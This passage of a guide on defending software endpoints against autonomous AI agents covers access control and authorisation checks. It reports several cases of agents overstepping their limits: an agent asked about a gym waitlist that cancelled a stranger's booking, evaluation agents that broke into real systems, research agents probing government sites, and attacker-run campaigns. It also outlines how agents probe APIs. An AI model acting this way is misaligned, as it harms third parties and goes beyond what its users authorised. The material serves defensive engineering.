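# Defending software endpoints against autonomous AI agents: access control, monitoring and secure development

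## What an endpoint is, and what happened when an AI agent tested a gym's

An endpoint is an address and operation through which a program accepts requests from other programs, such as "cancel reservation" in a booking system. Websites and phone apps send these requests when someone taps a button, and AI agents now send them too. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, carries them out with tools, reads the results and continues towards a goal, often with nobody monitoring it. Software owners have long protected their endpoints with permission checks, logs, alarms and security testing. Some of these defences work automatically and others depend on a person noticing trouble, a difference that matters a great deal when an agent is sending the requests.

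On 10 August 2026 ABC News, the Australian public broadcaster, reported a case from Melbourne in which a man it identified only as Andrew had asked an AI agent to book him into a popular morning class at his gym. A BBC report, which SigmaLive reprinted as *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, gave his full name, Andrew Bird, and placed the events in April. According to Men's Fitness, Bird is head of AI at the technology company Affinda. He was using OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects an AI model to services such as websites, email and calendars, and he sent it tasks through WhatsApp. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The same set-up had already managed his email and booked restaurants for him.

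Within minutes the agent had found a way to book classes weeks beyond the gym's normal limit. Bird was also fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that the booking system had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations", and said it had tried this on the person in first place. The cancellation went through, which moved Bird up to third. The security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced the reply in a blog post, *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026).

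Bird told the agent to put the other member back, but it could not because the booking system returned an error, according to The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* (2026). The displaced member would have had to rejoin at the back of the queue. The agent then apologized for making a live call when a dry run (a rehearsal that changes nothing) would have been enough. Bird had it draft an email to the gym's software supplier describing the flaw, and he approved the email before it was sent.

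Bird had asked whether something was possible, and the agent found out by doing it to a stranger. A cancellation sent to a live server takes effect even if it is meant as a test.

### How good the evidence is

The account rests entirely on Bird's word and his agent's messages. *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API* (Jungco, 2026) notes that the software supplier told ABC it does not discuss specific security matters, and that Anthropic did not answer the broadcaster. The coverage therefore contains no confirmation from anyone with access to the server's records. Bird declined to speak to the BBC and has deleted his blog post about the episode without explaining why. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the event to 30 April 2026 and uses the word "reportedly" in its entry.

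Many readers did not believe the story. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, found that the most popular comment in a Reddit discussion dismissed it because Bird's employer sells AI products to businesses. A commenter on Schneier's post pointed out that ABC's article describes the agent booking "months" ahead in one paragraph and "weeks" ahead in another. The same commenter argued that, for the story to be true, the gym would have had to expose its waitlist to the internet and let the agent impersonate anyone.

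The first half of that last objection is nearly right. Cancelling a particular person's place requires an identifier for the booking, so the agent must have received or guessed one. It may well have received one, since servers often send a member's browser more data than the page displays. The second half is wrong, because a server that doesn't check whose booking it is cancelling will let any member cancel it while logged in as themselves.

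Flaws of this sort are also very common. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that ranks software risks, put them first in both the 2019 and 2023 editions of its list for APIs, as the identity-software company Auth0 notes. The story is therefore plausible, but it remains unproven. It illustrates how an agent doing a routine task can run into a common flaw, but it isn't evidence of how often that happens.

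### Requests, and the page in front of them

When a member taps "cancel" in a gym's app, the app sends a request to a server, the supplier's computer that holds the bookings. The request specifies an operation and the record it applies to, usually identified by a number or code, and may include details such as a date. It also includes a credential (a password, key or token) that ties the request to an account. The server carries out or rejects the request and sends back a response, which may be data, a confirmation or an error. The set of requests that a program accepts from other programs is its application programming interface, or API.

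The AI Incident Database describes the gym's system as a GraphQL API. In GraphQL, many operations usually share a single web address, and the text of each request names the operation to run. An endpoint therefore has to mean an address and an operation together, because "book a class" and "cancel a reservation" may share an address and still need separate protection.

Members never see any of this. They see the user interface, a page or app that runs on their own phone or computer. Suppose its calendar stops after two weeks and its cancel button appears only beside the member's own bookings. These restrictions limit only what the page offers, even though they look like the gym's rules. The server can't reliably tell whether a request came from the official page, a script or an agent. Anyone who controls the device can send a request for a date beyond the two weeks, and if the server doesn't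 check that date against the booking window, the booking goes through.

Several readers on the technology forum Slashdot, commenting under *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Website In First Known Australian Autonomous Cyber Attack*, guessed that the gym's booking limit existed only in the web page in this way. Their guess fits what the agent reportedly did. One added that business rules belong in the "backend", meaning the server. Another said that a copy of the rule in the page is still useful because it spares the server some pointless requests, but that only the copy on the server gives protection.

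Rules enforced only in the interface survived for years because few gym members ever look behind the page, though a programmer always could have. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the AI found the flaw "faster than a human ever would", but nobody timed a human, and a competent tester might have needed only a few minutes. With an agent, nobody has to be looking for a flaw. APIs are made for programs to call, and calling one directly is often simpler for an agent than working through buttons and menus designed for people. An agent doing an ordinary task can therefore bypass the page, and every rule that exists only there, without being told to get around anything.

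### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

Authentication means establishing who is calling, while authorisation means deciding whether that caller may perform a particular action on a particular object at that moment. People often confuse the two, partly because logging in feels like getting permission.

The gym's failure was in authorisation. Nothing in the reports suggests that authentication failed. The agent stole no password, and the server presumably identified the request as coming from Bird's account. Booking too far ahead was a permitted action by the right caller on his own booking, but at a time when the rules did not yet allow it. Cancelling the first person on the waitlist was also a permitted action, since members may cancel, but on an object that belonged to somebody else. The second flaw is usually called broken object-level authorisation, or BOLA. The teaching page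 *Broken Object Level Authorization (BOLA)* describes it as an API that identifies the user correctly but does not verify that this user may access the specific thing requested. Both checks belong on the server, in code that runs on every request.

The software's permission checks were inconsistent, which made the damage harder to undo. According to Men's Fitness, the software checked permission when somebody created a reservation or joined a waitlist, but apparently not when somebody cancelled. That would explain why the agent could remove the stranger from the waitlist but could not put them back, which required creating an entry on another member's behalf. The server correctly rejected that request. A system with one missing check may let a caller make a change that the same caller cannot reverse. Only the operator, working from its own records, could have restored the stranger's place.

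### How an agent gets from an errand to an intrusion

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and partner agencies abroad, describes agents as relying on an AI model, such as a large language model, to interpret and reason. The model itself only produces text. Separate software called a harness, such as OpenClaw, turns that text into actions.

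The model and the harness work in a loop. The harness gives the model the user's goal, a list of available tools and a record of everything so far. The model outputs a next step, such as a request to the booking system. The harness sends the request and adds the server's response to the record, which the model then uses to choose another step. The loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished or a limit stops it. A confirmation shows that an action works, and an error often shows what to change, so an agent can keep trying after a refusal that would stop most people at a reception desk. Axios, in *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), found the same pattern across the incidents it reviewed, in which agents that met a barrier looked for another way through.

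An agent can behave this way without malice or any wish to cheat. In a PBS article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compared such conduct to a chess program that beats him, which is also just pursuing its objectives. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University said in the same article that developers train these models to follow users' instructions, which can conflict with other things people expect of an agent, such as not breaking into systems. Bird's request mentioned his place in the queue but not the other people in it.

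The day after ABC's report, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published a notice on the case. It classed the behaviour as specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with what the user intended. ASD advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to have a person review and approve what they do. It warned organisations with online services that agents might find and exploit vulnerabilities "at speed and scale". It also said developers should scan their software for vulnerabilities and use appropriate authentication processes.

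The last piece of advice, stronger authentication, is generally sound but doesn't address this case, because it would only have confirmed with more certainty that the caller was Andrew Bird. The notice lists poorly enforced boundaries and weak security controls among the things that make agents riskier, but its advice to developers never mentions authorisation, the check the gym's software reportedly lacked.

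Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that any harness could have produced the same result, and that the latest models from the leading laboratories will usually refuse this kind of behaviour. He may well be right, and such refusals help, but they are of limited use to the owner of an endpoint, who does not choose which model calls it, how old that model is or what its user has told it to do. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told the magazine that security can no longer rest "solely on whether an AI understands what is appropriate".

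### Three lines of defence and one test

The owner's choices fall into three groups. Access control determines what a caller may do with each request, including how much any one credential can reach. Monitoring records what callers do, compares it with normal behavior, and raises an alarm or blocks the caller. Secure development means designing, writing and testing software so that flaws like the gym's do not reach the public, and repairing those that do.

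The test for each of them is whether it works if no human reacts in time. In the gym case, Bird was the human in the loop. He was paying attention and objected as soon as he read the message, but the stranger had already lost the place. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds* (Ticong, 2026) reports a worse example from the same month. According to Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, a coding agent also running Claude Opus 4.6 came across an API token in an unrelated file and deleted a live database and its backups in nine seconds. That is too fast for any review process that depends on somebody reading an alert.

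An authorisation check on the server can easily pass this test because it runs before the action and doesn't depend on a person responding. But every operation needs the check, and the gym's software seems to have had it on two out of three. Monitoring passes less easily. A single cancellation by a logged-in member looks like any other, and an alarm that reaches an engineer ten minutes later can help explain the loss but can't prevent it, unless the system also blocks the caller or reverses the change automatically. Developers do most secure development work before any caller arrives and can spend days on it, but they have to fix a flaw before an agent's task first leads through it, and they won't know in advance when that will be.

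## How agents probe endpoints, and who sends them

Probing means sending requests to an endpoint to learn what it permits, regardless of what its user interface shows. Security testers do this by hand, and scanning programs do it in bulk. Agents now do it too. Criminals use them to break into systems, AI laboratories have accidentally let some reach outside systems, and private users give them everyday tasks. A server receives much the same requests in all three cases.

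### The stages of a probe

An agent usually starts a probe by listing the operations a program offers. It can do this without breaking in, using published documentation, the code that a website sends to every visitor's browser, and sometimes the API itself, since some APIs return a description of their operations on request. If a supplier has removed an operation from its app but left it running on the server, old documentation or code may still reveal it.

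The agent then learns the endpoint's intended rules from documentation and many of its actual rules from error messages. If a server returns "no such booking" for one number and "not permitted" for another, the second number belongs to a real booking. An error that names a missing field shows the agent what to add to its next request. Developers write helpful errors for other developers, but a language model can use them just as well.

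Once the agent has a rough idea of the rules, it changes one thing at a time (a booking number, a date, the credential) and compares the responses. If a request succeeds when it should have failed, the agent records that as a finding. Cairn, an open-source program that appears in several of the campaigns below, organizes this process. *Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026) describes it as a general problem-solving engine that attackers have adapted for their own use. Each project has a starting point and a goal. Agents post their discoveries to a shared board as "facts" and their chosen next steps as "intents", and a human operator can add hints. Every agent on the project can read the facts and hints, so one agent's discovery can save the others from repeating its work.

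The agent can also combine small weaknesses into an attack. For example, a gym's server might send every member the booking numbers for a whole class, and its cancel operation might not check who owns a booking. The leaked numbers look harmless by themselves, and the missing check is hard to exploit without them. Together they let any member cancel every booking in the class. A developer who ranks flaws one by one may well put off fixing the leak.

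### How this differs from a scanner or a human tester

A conventional scanner works through a library of known flaws, sending requests that would reveal each one and checking whether the response matches a pattern. This is fast, uses few resources, and works well for finding an outdated version of a popular product. It is poor at finding missing authorisation checks, because the endpoint returns the same confirmation whether or not it should have allowed the cancellation. To tell the two cases apart, a caller has to know whose booking it was and what the gym allows. An agent can often get the rules from the documentation, and it can tell which bookings are its own from the account it is using.

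Pattern matching is also less reliable against agents. Many security products recognise intruders by the tools they use. The Hacker News (2026) reported on two groups of intrusions, one of which reached six government bodies in Mexico around the turn of the year. The agents wrote their own tools and scripts as they went, so these products had fewer known tools to detect.

Human testers can understand a site's rules, but they are paid by the hour. Most will stop after a day or two without a result, because another day would cost more than the site is likely to be worth. Agents also stop when a budget runs out or the model rates the target as hopeless, but an extra day of agent testing may cost only a few dollars.

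### Agents run by attackers

Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, reconstructed one autonomous session of 7 May 2026 from the attacker's files. A Chinese-speaking operator sent tasks through Telegram to an open-source harness running the Chinese model DeepSeek. Unit 42 found no record of human instructions after the initial task.

The agent began with a published flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 Langflow servers on the internet, one of which ran a vulnerable version. The attack needed either automatic login or a publicly shared workflow, and this server had neither. The model's log recorded the number of exploitable servers as "probably 0". The agent then compared ten families of products by how many installations it could find, looked through public attack code, and switched to n8n, a workflow tool with 25,209 exposed installations in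 China. It sampled about 100 of these, checked the versions of roughly 40, and found three vulnerable ones. The attack it had downloaded needed a form that anyone could use without logging in. By the end of the recovered record, the agent had found only forms that required a login, and more than 50 further targets had no public form.

The autonomous part of the campaign therefore did not break into any systems. The same person, using conventional tools, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other servers. Unit 42 still regards the agent's work as a warning because it selected targets in minutes, a job the team thinks would have taken hundreds of hours by hand. Ordinary settings stopped the agent without anyone at the target organisations having to notice it, but Unit 42 adds that it would have broken into servers with weaker defaults.

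By October an operator with similar tools was having much more success. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) described a Chinese-speaking hacker who had entered websites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins. The information came from Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, who had found Cairn control panels that operators had left open to the internet. Fagerland linked 14 panels and more than 1,100 attack projects to this activity.

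Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters article, reports that the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites since 25 September. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. The agents appeared to run on both DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code, and Fagerland estimated that they had used about $5,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. That comes to about $50 per break-in.

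The hacker contributed little. The hacker's instructions outlined some preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Software also seems to have done much of the task-setting. A typical task, in Fagerland's translation, listed shopping sites in four countries and included a note that an automated browser had already confirmed that they accepted orders.

The reports give less detail about what was weak. In one case, the agents found nothing wrong with a large company's main application, where a scanner would probably have stopped. They then searched records for related servers, located a control panel exposed to the internet, and found a subtle fault in how it processed data. After hours of trial and error, they reported running commands on the server.

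The figure of "more than 100 companies" also needs some care, because Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took from any of them. SharkNinja told Reuters that the hacker had reached a standalone site that held only product support information. Cummins was looking into a site that an outside vendor runs for it, and Deere had no indication of access to sensitive information.

Other campaigns did clearer damage. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) reconstructs an operation against online shops that ran almost unattended. Over six days in September, the operator launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. Over the whole campaign, the agents took at least 600,000 unexpired card records from two companies. In one case, an agent's clean-up routine destroyed the victim's data. SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach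 Payment Processors* (2026) reports the theft of 737,793 cards from three payment processors. According to ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026), the operator pointed agents at 26 payment and affiliate providers within nine days in November. The methods were "nothing exotic" and included exploiting React2Shell, a flaw that had been public for almost a year.

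Most of the 23 hours per break-in goes on finding a way in. Once an attacker has one that works on many servers, agents can break in at machine speed, meaning they try and adapt faster than humans can review each step. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, published a timeline of an AI-run campaign against PaperCut, a print-management product. The attacker had prepared a separate kit for each target the evening before. After the launch, the agents entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 within the first hour.

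All these figures come from a biased sample. Unit 42, Fagerland, Sela and SOCRadar got their evidence from attackers' own servers, and in at least three of the four cases the operator or the agent had left the server open to the internet. Unit 42's attacker was exposed because the agent shared an entire home directory when asked to start a file server. Operators who protect their servers are missing from this evidence, and nobody knows whether they do better or worse. Some of the reported successes also rest partly on the agents' own logs, which can overstate what happened. Sela lists claims from these logs as one of three kinds of evidence, alongside stolen data and card-skimming code found on live sites.

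### Agents from AI laboratories

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs and identifies six in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to three organisations.

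The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the task is to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. People had ordered an attack, but on a fictional target. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet reachable. In one run, a research model that could not reach its practice target scanned about 9,000 others. It got into one company's application using credentials from an exposed debug page and SQL injection, which inserts database commands through an ordinary input. Across the three incidents, the weaknesses were basic, such as poor passwords and endpoints without authentication.

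The most serious incident involved four runs of Claude Opus 4.7, which reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In all four, the model concluded in its written reasoning that the system was real, but no run stopped for that reason. The research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, but it had already broken in. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

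AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, had a similar incident in the same month. It ran a single security challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet, for a total of 19 actions. AISI's rate of about one run in 12 isn't comparable with Anthropic's six in 141,006, because Anthropic counted across many different evaluations and AISI counted within one that went wrong.

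In those cases somebody had asked for hacking, but agents from OpenAI also probed public websites while looking up statistics. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines the public records of urlquery.net, a service that opens web addresses and reports what it finds. Agents had been using it to get around limits on their internet access. On 6 March, one agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement figures requested the data directly, then tried a service that converts web pages to text, and finally put a small program in a web address.

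In May and June, agents went further and tried to exploit flaws at three data providers after failing to get the data they were looking for: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Cable and colleagues counted only a few attempts at each and saw no sign that any succeeded. They link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed are its own.

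Australia's government gave a more serious account. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that an OpenAI agent had accessed both public and non-public data from the Department of Health's website in June, according to The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*. Both accounts can be right, because the public records show only the traffic that passed through one outside service. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours examining publicly available data and found that agents had got into staging environments, the trial copies of a site that developers use before release. Some of the agents' methods had erased records or put them out of reach, so the team could not rule out access to sensitive data. The agents' original tasks seem to have been research into health and other statistics, possibly as part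 of an evaluation.

*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same Transluce-led group, describes two further attempts by agents, both crude and unsuccessful, on a US Department of Education database and on Library and Archives Canada. It also reports aggressive probing of many other government sites, again with no sign that the agents obtained anything non-public.

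Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that some of the agents did not need to exploit a software flaw. The researcher Kenneth DeGraff found that they had searched the web for exposed API keys, including one on a code-sharing page, and used them to pull figures from an FBI crime-statistics site. The statistics were public and the keys were valid, so the agents bypassed only a restriction on bots. They also requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, which left their FBI queries and somebody's access key in a publicly readable log.

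None of these reports gives a cost per attempt. The cost was probably too small for a laboratory running thousands of agents to track.

### Personal assistants on errands

There is much less evidence on private users' agents. The best-known case is still the Melbourne gym booking. If Bird's account is accurate, it required a question about the waitlist, one unchecked cancellation and perhaps a few cents' worth of tokens.

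The OpenAI cases help to fill the gap, because looking up prescription figures or crime statistics is an ordinary task for an assistant. They suggest that an agent can start probing even when its task doesn't mention security. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks and ran the environment in which Anthropic's incidents occurred, warns in a paper on emergent cyber behaviour that an agent can take significant offensive actions, even against its own owner, when neither its designers nor an attacker has directed it to.

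A released product has protections that a laboratory test leaves out. Anthropic states that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the actions in its three incidents. That is plausible for scanning 9,000 hosts or publishing malicious code. It is much less reassuring for the gym case, because a generally available Claude model chose the cancellation there and a hacking filter would have found very little to flag.

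### Tests of agents on web flaws

Controlled tests show agents' skill better than incidents do, because the tester knows how many flaws there were to find. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, every AI model solved the same nine of ten challenges. When the agents had to pick their own targets within a wide domain, they did worse, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

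Solving a prepared challenge costs very little. Wizwand's *Vulnerability Exploitation on XBOW (full)*, a leaderboard for a widely used set of deliberately flawed web applications, lists a cost of about 11 cents per solved challenge for the agent system AWE and 27 cents for another, MAPTA. The AWE entry is slightly inconsistent, since its total cost implies 68 solved challenges and its total tokens imply 54, but either count puts the cost below 15 cents per solved challenge.

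The challenges behind these numbers are easier than real sites in one respect, because each contains a flag that shows the agent it has succeeded. Irregular expects more false findings on real sites, which have no flags. This should affect missing authorisation checks more than most flaws, because the agent has to establish that the record it opened belongs to somebody else. The leaderboard combines all kinds of flaw into a single total, so it doesn't show how well agents find missing authorisation checks.

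### What a break-in costs, and which sites are worth one

Bulk scanning and published attack code were cheap long before agents. The expensive part was paying a skilled person to read the scanner's output, work out how a particular site behaved and keep trying. Agents have cut that cost, as well as the cost of writing new attack code. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan gave two agents a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, and set them a series of exploit-writing challenges. They solved most of the challenges in under an hour, and a full run of 30 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.5 cost about $30.

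A little arithmetic shows why this matters to small sites. An attacker who wants money gains from trying a site if

*p × V > c*

where *p* is the chance of getting in, *V* is what a break-in is worth and *c* is the cost of an attempt. In the campaign that Reuters described, $5,000 spread over 1,200 sites is about $4 per attempt, close to the $5 per project in Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026). About one attempt in 12 succeeded. A break-in therefore had to be worth only about $50 to cover the cost of the model. Now take a human intruder who values an hour at $50 and gives each site one eight-hour day (these two figures are invented for comparison). An attempt costs $400, and at the same success rate a break-in has to bring in $4,800. Every site worth something between $50 and $4,800 to a thief was once a poor use of a skilled person's day and is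 now worth a try. A product support page could easily fall in that range, and so could the booking system of a single gym.

The estimate is rough, and estimates for the other campaigns differ. Sela puts the cost at about $25 per company, and ThreatRoundup gives $3 per target for the attack on payment processors. The figures differ partly because some count attempts and others count break-ins. All of them leave out the operator's own time, the rented servers and the work of turning stolen cards into money, which agents have not obviously made cheaper. No one has shown that most of the 100 or so break-ins earned their operator anything. Fagerland thinks the operator wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems, to profit from later.

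Attackers may also pay nothing for the model. Petri's *Attackers Exploit Exposed Enterprise AI Infrastructure to Power Autonomous Agents* summarises findings by the security company Zenity that attackers connect their agents to AI services that businesses have left open to the internet, so the businesses pay for the tokens. This brings *c* in the formula close to zero, which makes almost any site worth an attempt.

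The formula doesn't apply to agents on errands, because nobody has weighed what the site is worth to a thief. OpenAI's agents tried to get into the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's site because it held figures they were looking for. Nolan reported that they also made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built, because it was a convenient place to leave each other links.

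## Checking permission on every request

Before cancelling a gym membership, the server checks whether the account making the call has permission to change the record named in the request. This check doesn't depend on telling a thief's agent from a member's assistant, which can send identical requests.

### What the server has to decide

An authorisation decision is a function with four inputs and a yes-or-no result:

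*allow(caller, action, object, state)*

The caller is the account behind the credential. The action is an operation such as "cancel", and the object is the record it would affect, such as reservation 4182. State is everything else the rule depends on, such as the time, the number of places left or whether the member has paid. A request that should be allowed at noon may have to be refused at one o'clock because the class has since started.

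To check permission, the server takes the action and the object's name from the request, identifies the caller from the credential, and gets everything else it needs from its own records and clock. It has to ignore any statement in the request that the sender is an administrator or owns the object, because whoever controls the sending device can write anything there.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, used airline bookings to show how permissions differ between callers. A reservations clerk may cancel a booking for any passenger whose name the clerk can supply. A member of the boarding staff may also print the passenger list, but only for their own flights. The airline withholds the list from the clerk so that a police request for it goes to the right manager. The clerk's permission to cancel is sensible for an employee, but if Bird's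 account is right, the gym's software gave roughly the same permission to its customers.

### Four checks and their order

The server can split the decision into four checks. The first is whether the caller may use the function at all. For example, a gym member may cancel a reservation but may not delete a class from the timetable. Palo Alto Networks places this check before the business logic, the code that carries out the operation. OWASP calls a failure of this check broken function-level authorisation. Dify, an open-source platform for building AI applications, had this flaw. Its web page let only administrators switch applications on and off, but its API accepted the same request from other users, according to *Issue 270* of an API security newsletter.

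Developers often protect one operation on a record and forget another. *Broken Access Control* (Tanner, 2026), an article for the security-testing company StackHawk, describes a server that checks permission to read a user's record but not to delete it, so a caller can delete a record they aren't allowed to view.

The next check is whether the caller may perform the requested action on this particular record. When this check fails, the flaw is called broken object-level authorisation or, in many documents, an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). The gym's cancellation had this flaw. According to OWASP's description, in a copy hosted by Netrun Security, the caller is allowed to use the function, but not on the record they name. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, a 2023 advisory written with two US agencies, covers changing and deleting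 other people's data as well as reading it.

Permission to access a record doesn't always include permission to read or change every field in it. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Broken Object Property Level Authorization?* describes APIs that grant access to a whole object without restricting which of its properties the caller can read or modify. For example, a waitlist response might show a member their own position but also include everyone else's names and booking numbers. Tanner describes a profile endpoint that copies every field in a request into the user's record, which lets an ordinary user add a field that makes them an administrator. Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks* explains that OWASP listed these two faults separately until 2023, when it combined them because they have the same root cause.

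Finally, the server applies the business rules currently in force, such as the gym's booking window or a checkout's requirement that somebody approve an earlier step before the last one is accepted. Tanner notes that testers easily miss failures to enforce these rules because no request looks wrong on its own.

Running the checks in this order saves work, since the first needs only the caller's role and the later ones need database records. It also prevents a small leak. If the server applied the business rule before checking access to the object, a stranger would learn something about another member's reservation from a reply such as "this class has already started".

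### A cancellation endpoint, broken and repaired

The gym's real code is not public. The pseudocode below is an invented example that would behave as Bird's agent described:

```
cancel(request):
    caller = account_for(request.credential)
    if caller is none: refuse
    delete reservation request.reservation_id
```

The first two lines of the body establish who is calling. Nothing after them depends on the answer, so any member who has logged in can cancel any reservation. A repaired version might look like this:

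```
cancel(request):
    caller = account_for(request.credential)
    if caller is none: refuse
    if caller.role may not cancel: refuse

    reservation = find(request.reservation_id)
    if reservation is none or reservation.owner != caller.id:
        reply "not found"

    if server_time() >= reservation.class_start: refuse
    mark reservation as cancelled
```

Proton, which sells encrypted email and other privacy software, argues that one line of authorisation logic on the cancellation endpoint would have stopped the incident. In this example, that line compares the reservation's owner with the caller. It also gives the same reply whether a reservation does not exist or belongs to somebody else, so an agent that tries a series of reservation numbers can't tell from the replies which are real.

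The code has to get the owner's identity from the stored reservation. If a request carries both a member number and a reservation number, and the code checks only that the member number matches the caller's, a caller can pass the check by sending their own member number with a stranger's reservation number. OWASP warns, in text that Netrun Security copies, that comparing the logged-in user's ID with an ID in the request solves only a small subset of cases.

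Developers can also build the ownership condition into the database command itself, as a guide by the security company SecureLayer7 recommends:

```
mark as cancelled the reservation
    where id = request.reservation_id
    and owner = caller.id
```

If the owner doesn't match, the command finds no reservation and changes nothing. SecureLayer7 considers this check much harder to forget than a separate comparison after the record loads.

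The other half of the gym story, booking weeks too far ahead, needs a rule on the server:

```
book(request):
    caller = account_for(request.credential)
    if caller is none: refuse
    if caller.role may not book: refuse

    class = find_class(request.class_id)
    if class is none: reply "not found"
    if class.start <= server_time(): refuse
    if class.start > server_time() + 14 days: refuse
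    if class is full: refuse

    create reservation with owner = caller.id, class = class.id
```

This code takes only the class number from the request body. It gets the start time from the class record, the current time from the server's clock, and the owner from the credential. An extra field naming a different owner therefore has no effect, which satisfies the field check.

If two requests arrive together when one place is left, both may still pass the "full" test before either creates a reservation. People tapping a screen rarely trigger this fault, but an agent sending requests in parallel can do so by accident. The database therefore has to test and book in a single step that no other request can interrupt.

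### Why a hard-to-guess identifier isn't a check

If reservations have consecutive numbers, a caller who holds 4182 can try 4183. Some developers therefore rely on identifiers that nobody could guess. A common choice has 122 random bits, which gives about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values. An agent making a million guesses a second would need far longer than the age of the universe to find a particular one.

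But an agent doesn't have to guess an identifier that the server has already sent it. Identifiers appear in class lists, confirmation emails, web addresses and logs, because programs need them to refer to records and nobody designed them to be secret. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder worked out how long an intruder would need to try every four-letter password. They cautioned that such calculations are of little use for many protection mechanisms, because intruders succeed by indirect means such as finding an error in the implementation.

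If knowing an identifier is enough to cancel a booking, the identifier is acting as a credential. Some services do this on purpose, for example with a "manage your booking" link that works without a login. They must treat the link like a password, keep it out of lists and logs, and make it expire. For ordinary records, a1m's *Insecure Direct Object References (IDOR)* recommends complex identifiers as an additional layer, but still calls for a permission check on each object. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* suggests exposing fewer identifiers. For example, a request for "my account details" needs no account number, because the server can find the account from the caller's credential.

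### Three principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial grew out of work on Multics, an early computer system that many people used at once. Saltzer had published five design principles in 1974, according to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* (2012), and the tutorial expanded them to eight. Three of the eight apply directly to endpoints.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, which designers tend to leave out. Reusing the result of an earlier check saves time but is risky, because the caller's authority may have changed since. If a gym's system stores "this person is a receptionist" for a day, it can keep accepting cancellations from that person for hours after the gym dismisses them.

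The principle of fail-safe defaults, now usually called deny by default, is to refuse every request that no rule expressly allows. This makes developers' mistakes easier to notice. If a developer forgets a rule, a legitimate user is blocked and complains, whereas in a system that permits by default, the same mistake leaves a security hole that stays open because everything still works and nobody complains.

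Least privilege means giving each user and program only the permissions its job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to examine afterward. For an agent, least privilege depends mostly on the credential it carries, which the next section covers.

The paper also gives a reason missing checks survive for years. Developers don't notice unwanted ways in during normal use, because normal use doesn't usually include attempts to take them. This is much less true when the users are agents instead of people on a booking page. The paper even allows that "a lack of knowledge about computers" might protect some systems adequately, and many small booking systems have in effect relied on that.

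*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that least privilege had become a staple of security practice, while complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

### Where to put the check

In many programs, each endpoint contains its own permission check. This puts the rule next to the code it protects, where the developer has the record at hand and knows what the operation does, but somebody has to remember to add the check every time. In a hypothetical program with 200 endpoints, where developers get each check right 99% of the time, the chance that all 200 are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A human tester with one day may miss the two or so that are wrong, but an agent can try all 200.

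The alternative is a central enforcement point, code that every request passes through before it reaches any endpoint. OWASP's cheat sheet recommends technology that applies checks across the whole application, and names components of several popular web frameworks that can do it. If the enforcement point also denies requests by default, a new operation without a rule doesn't work, and the developer finds out the first time they try it.

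Central enforcement has its own ways of failing:

- It may see too little. Code that knows the caller's role and the requested operation can check the function, but it can't say who owns reservation 4182 without looking it up. In a GraphQL API such as the gym's, a rule attached to the shared web address can't even separate booking from cancelling.
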